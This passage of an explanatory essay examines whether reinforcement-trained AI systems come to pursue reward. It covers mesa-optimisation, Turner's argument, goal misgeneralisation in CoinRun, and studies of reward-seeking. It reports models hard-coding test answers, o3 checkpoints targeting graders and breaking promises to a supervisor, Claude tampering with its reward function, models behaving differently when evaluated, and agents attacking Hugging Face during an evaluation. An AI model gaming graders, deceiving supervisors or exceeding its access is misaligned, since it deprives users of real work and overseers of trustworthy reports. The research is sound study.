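*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) describes this as the difference between a system that something else has optimised and a system that optimises. The reward normally enters only between actions, when the learning rule adjusts the policy. Mikulik concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. This goes too far, since the dispatcher tries to keep farmers from feeling let down, guided by her beliefs about them, even though she has no direct access to their feelings. A trained system could pursue reward in the same way, guided by beliefs about what earns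 it. The argument does show that training a system with a reward doesn't by itself make that reward the system's objective.

### Objectives inside the system

Mikulik's essay is an informal introduction to a longer report that he wrote with four others, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The report calls the criterion that training uses to select a system the *base objective*. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training sometimes produces a system that is itself an optimiser, which the report calls a *mesa-optimiser*. The criterion in that system's search is the *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The *behavioural objective* is what an observer would recover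 by perfect inverse reinforcement learning.

The base objective is a stated objective, and the behavioural objective is a fitted utility. The mesa-objective comes closest to a held value, but the two differ because people can care about things without searching for the plan that scores highest on a formula.

A bottle cap has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search for anything, even though someone searched through possible designs to find one that would keep water in. Its behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which is no more informative than the function that makes the twitching robot a maximiser. Evolution, however, did produce optimisers. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people make plans to get other things, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the evolution example only as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close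 scrutiny.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mismatch between what the programmers want and the base objective an *outer alignment* problem. The proxies Hitch complained about are examples. A mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective is an *inner alignment* problem, and it can remain even when the programmers have written down exactly what they want.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Mikulik treats "optimiser" as a metaphor and worries about any system that competently pursues something, whether or not it maximises. This broader concern is harder to investigate because such a system may contain no formula to find.

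### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above other things. It also claims that people misunderstand what a reward is. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another, whereas a reward changes the network that receives it.

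The claim about what a reward is seems right as an account of how training works. An engineer who gives a driver 4.5 points for reaching the halfway café may only want to speed up learning, and need not think cafés are good. But a reward can adjust numbers like θ in the program and also represent the firm's goals. Such a reward exists if those goals satisfy Bowling and colleagues' axioms.

The prediction requires a test of what an agent values, so Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally or searching for it.

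Turner illustrates the prediction with someone eating pizza. The taste produces a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. He also imagines a person training a robot to put rubbish in a bin. The person presses a button each time the robot succeeds, and the robot eventually learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, because its training strengthened decisions about rubbish. If it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

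A common objection is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that the same argument would prove that people want most of all to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours robots that like red objects as much as robots that like reward.

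Turner accepts that some methods would produce reward maximisers. One is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 100 that takes ten steps to reach is eventually worth about 39 at the start, so the agent will pass up an adjacent reward of 10. In Turner's example, such an agent would cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. He argues that the guarantee of reward maximisation depends on conditions that fail in practice, because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This argument is less reassuring for a system with a good model of the world, which can plan to get something it has never tried.

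In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy without a separate model of the effects of actions. The program that chooses between the truck and the van learned this way.

### Systems that do track reward

The limitation leaves out some important systems. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches ahead for moves that are likely to win, and it is rewarded for winning. In another common arrangement, a language model writes several answers, and a second program scores them and returns the best. The language model on its own may not be aiming for a high score, but the combined system searches for one directly.

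Even a model-free method can produce a policy that tracks reward. If the firm changes which vehicle scores after every 20 deliveries, a program that can only learn a fixed habit will score on about half of its deliveries, but one that can see its last choice and last score can learn the rule "repeat what scored, otherwise switch". This rule fails once after each change and scores on the other 19 deliveries, even after training has stopped.

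Suppose a software fault gives the truck a point every morning, even when it never leaves the yard. The program will keep choosing the truck. By Turner's definition, the program is a reward optimiser, at least in this narrow setting, although its whole policy is a one-line rule. It was trained with the kind of method that his prediction covers. The example shows that training with a model-free method doesn't prevent a system from learning such a rule, though it doesn't show that large models learn rules like this.

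Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore contribute to an early success, in which case training will strengthen them. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case, and he has since said that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he then believed. He also observed in the original essay that a broad curriculum might favour thinking about reward, since it would help with both mazes and sonnets, while most other habits would help with only one.

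### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration that an agent can learn a goal other than its reward. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, using a policy-gradient method called PPO.

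The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but gets a low reward because it seems to pursue a different objective.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only ran or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

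In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event. Any policy would therefore have scored the same if the reward had been for reaching the end, and no amount of training on those levels could favour one goal over the other. Which goal the network learned had to depend on something else, such as which was easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this ambiguity, in which several goals fit the same reward, to inverse reinforcement learning, where several rewards can fit the same behaviour.

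More varied training levels reduce the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

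Armstrong and colleagues took another approach, using a proprietary algorithm that their paper promotes. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. This choice supplied a single bit of information that the original levels did not contain. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

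The original agent may not have had a single goal. PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides the adjustments to the actor. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The critic still gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor seemed to pursue whatever lay to the right, while the critic seemed to favour the wall, and the coin was not the goal of either.

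"Move right" may also be too simple to count as a goal. A better candidate comes from another of their games, in which the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, though in training they had only been a means to reward.

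These experiments show that training on a reward doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. Langosco and colleagues state that the experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, since nobody showed that the agents were searching internally. The experiments are also weak evidence about language models, because the agents were small networks whose training included no text about rewards.

### Three claims about a score

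People often move from one of the following claims to another without noticing, although each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | The agent in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| It scores well. | Its scores | True in training, but much less so when the coin moves |
| It behaves as if it wanted the score. | Whether its behaviour changes when it has reason to think that something else scores | Apparently false, since it ran past a visible coin |
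| It represents the score as a goal. | What it computes internally, and what happens when researchers interfere with that | The critic predicts reward, but the actor doesn't consistently follow the critic |

The program with a single number θ scores well without behaving as if it wanted the score or representing a goal. The program that repeats actions that scored well does behave as if it wanted the score, but its one-line rule hardly represents a goal.

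### What reward hacking shows

Reward hacking is in one way the opposite of what happened in CoinRun, because a model that hacks its reward gets a high score. In a typical case, a language model is asked to write a function that passes some tests, and it writes one that hard-codes the answers needed to pass.

Several recent models behave this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same test set-up. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, also studied *checkpoints* (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed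 to reveal an interest in the grader, the program that scores a model's work, two checkpoints took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts and reasoned in writing about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, where fewer situations invite such behaviour.

Turner has argued that reward hacking doesn't show that models want reward, because the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to get a high score, such as copying the expected answers into its code. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. He says nearly all the reward hacking researchers have seen is specification gaming. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, a version of Claude that could change its own reward function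 did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner adds that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", this is weak evidence that it wants reward. The model may be speaking loosely, imitating what it has read about AI, or using reward as a means to something else.

A high rate of hacking doesn't show why a model hacks. A model that copies the expected answers may be aiming for reward, or it may be aiming to pass the tests because the user asked for code that passes. It may also just be acting from habit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as ones to skip, without aiming for reward.

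A low rate of tampering with the reward function is not strong evidence that a system lacks the goal of getting a high score. A system with that goal might leave the function alone because it could score well without tampering, or because it expected someone to notice. A better test would change what the system believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

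Højmark and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They could not just tell the model what the grader wanted, because a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants to see. In some transcripts, models said they would side with users because graders would reward that. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

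Instead, the researchers trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. They made two copies of the model. One read that the grader prefers a certain style of code while some other authority prefers the opposite, and the other read the reverse. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an imaginary European law. The measure is

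(how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it).

If the first copy uses the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

The opposing authority matters because a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. In an early trial without an opposing authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

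The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader before training. That is plausible, but the method may also favour the grader somewhat. The change during training is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap at any one time.

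They found that in o3, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew across four checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. This is how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

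| | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, and its behaviour changed because it came to believe that honesty would score well.

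The method also bears on whether reward hacking is evidence that a model wants the score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two models to hack their rewards. After this training, the average gap on one feature of coding style rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So learning to hack can make a model much more responsive to graders in general, or only a little more. Hacking is some evidence that a model behaves as if it wanted the score, but this still needs to be measured separately.

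These results make it hard to maintain that reward is irrelevant to what o3's late checkpoint was pursuing, but they don't directly test the choice in Turner's definition, which is between reward without the task and the task without reward. A model that breaks its promise gets both the reward and the finished task, and code works equally well in either style. One transcript comes closer to his test. A user asked the late checkpoint for a random odd number, while some stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and it answered 4. The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't establish that the model reliably chooses this way.

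Turner has since set a stricter standard for concluding that ordinary training has produced a reward optimiser. The system must choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings, and must also try to influence the reward signal itself. The second requirement seems too strict, because an agent can want reward without trying to influence the signal.

The effect may also be limited to situations that resemble training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks and still try to satisfy the user in an ordinary conversation. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a contribution to an online debate about this, argues that unconditional reward-seeking poorly explains people's everyday experience with the same models. This is a good objection to the idea that models pursue reward everywhere, but it doesn't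 address what they do when they believe someone is grading them.

### Is the score a goal?

Evidence that a model represents its grader has to come from inside the model. Højmark and colleagues summarise such findings by Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When researchers steered the network away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

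The result for Fable 5 is the stronger of the two because it shows that the model uses the representation, not just that it has it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) classify both results as evidence of awareness of graders, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. The caution is right, since a model can take its grader into account without seeking reward.

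A system that aims at a high score may want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. An employee who studies her manager's moods may want praise, or she may want to keep her job so she can keep helping farmers. Similarly, a model might seek high scores so that training won't change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately covers both cases, because both kinds of system do what they believe the grader rewards. METR's August 2026 report on OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation leaves the same question open, since it found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked.

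A system that wants the score for its own sake should still pursue it once the score can no longer affect anything else the system wants, while one that used the score as a means should stop. This difference will show only if the system believes that the score no longer has those effects, and a system that suspects it is being tested may not believe this.

More training of the same kind won't settle which goal a system has. A system whose goal is a high score, and which correctly predicts what the grader likes, will score as well as one that shares its developers' goals. The learning rule uses only the scores, so it doesn't favor either goal over the other.
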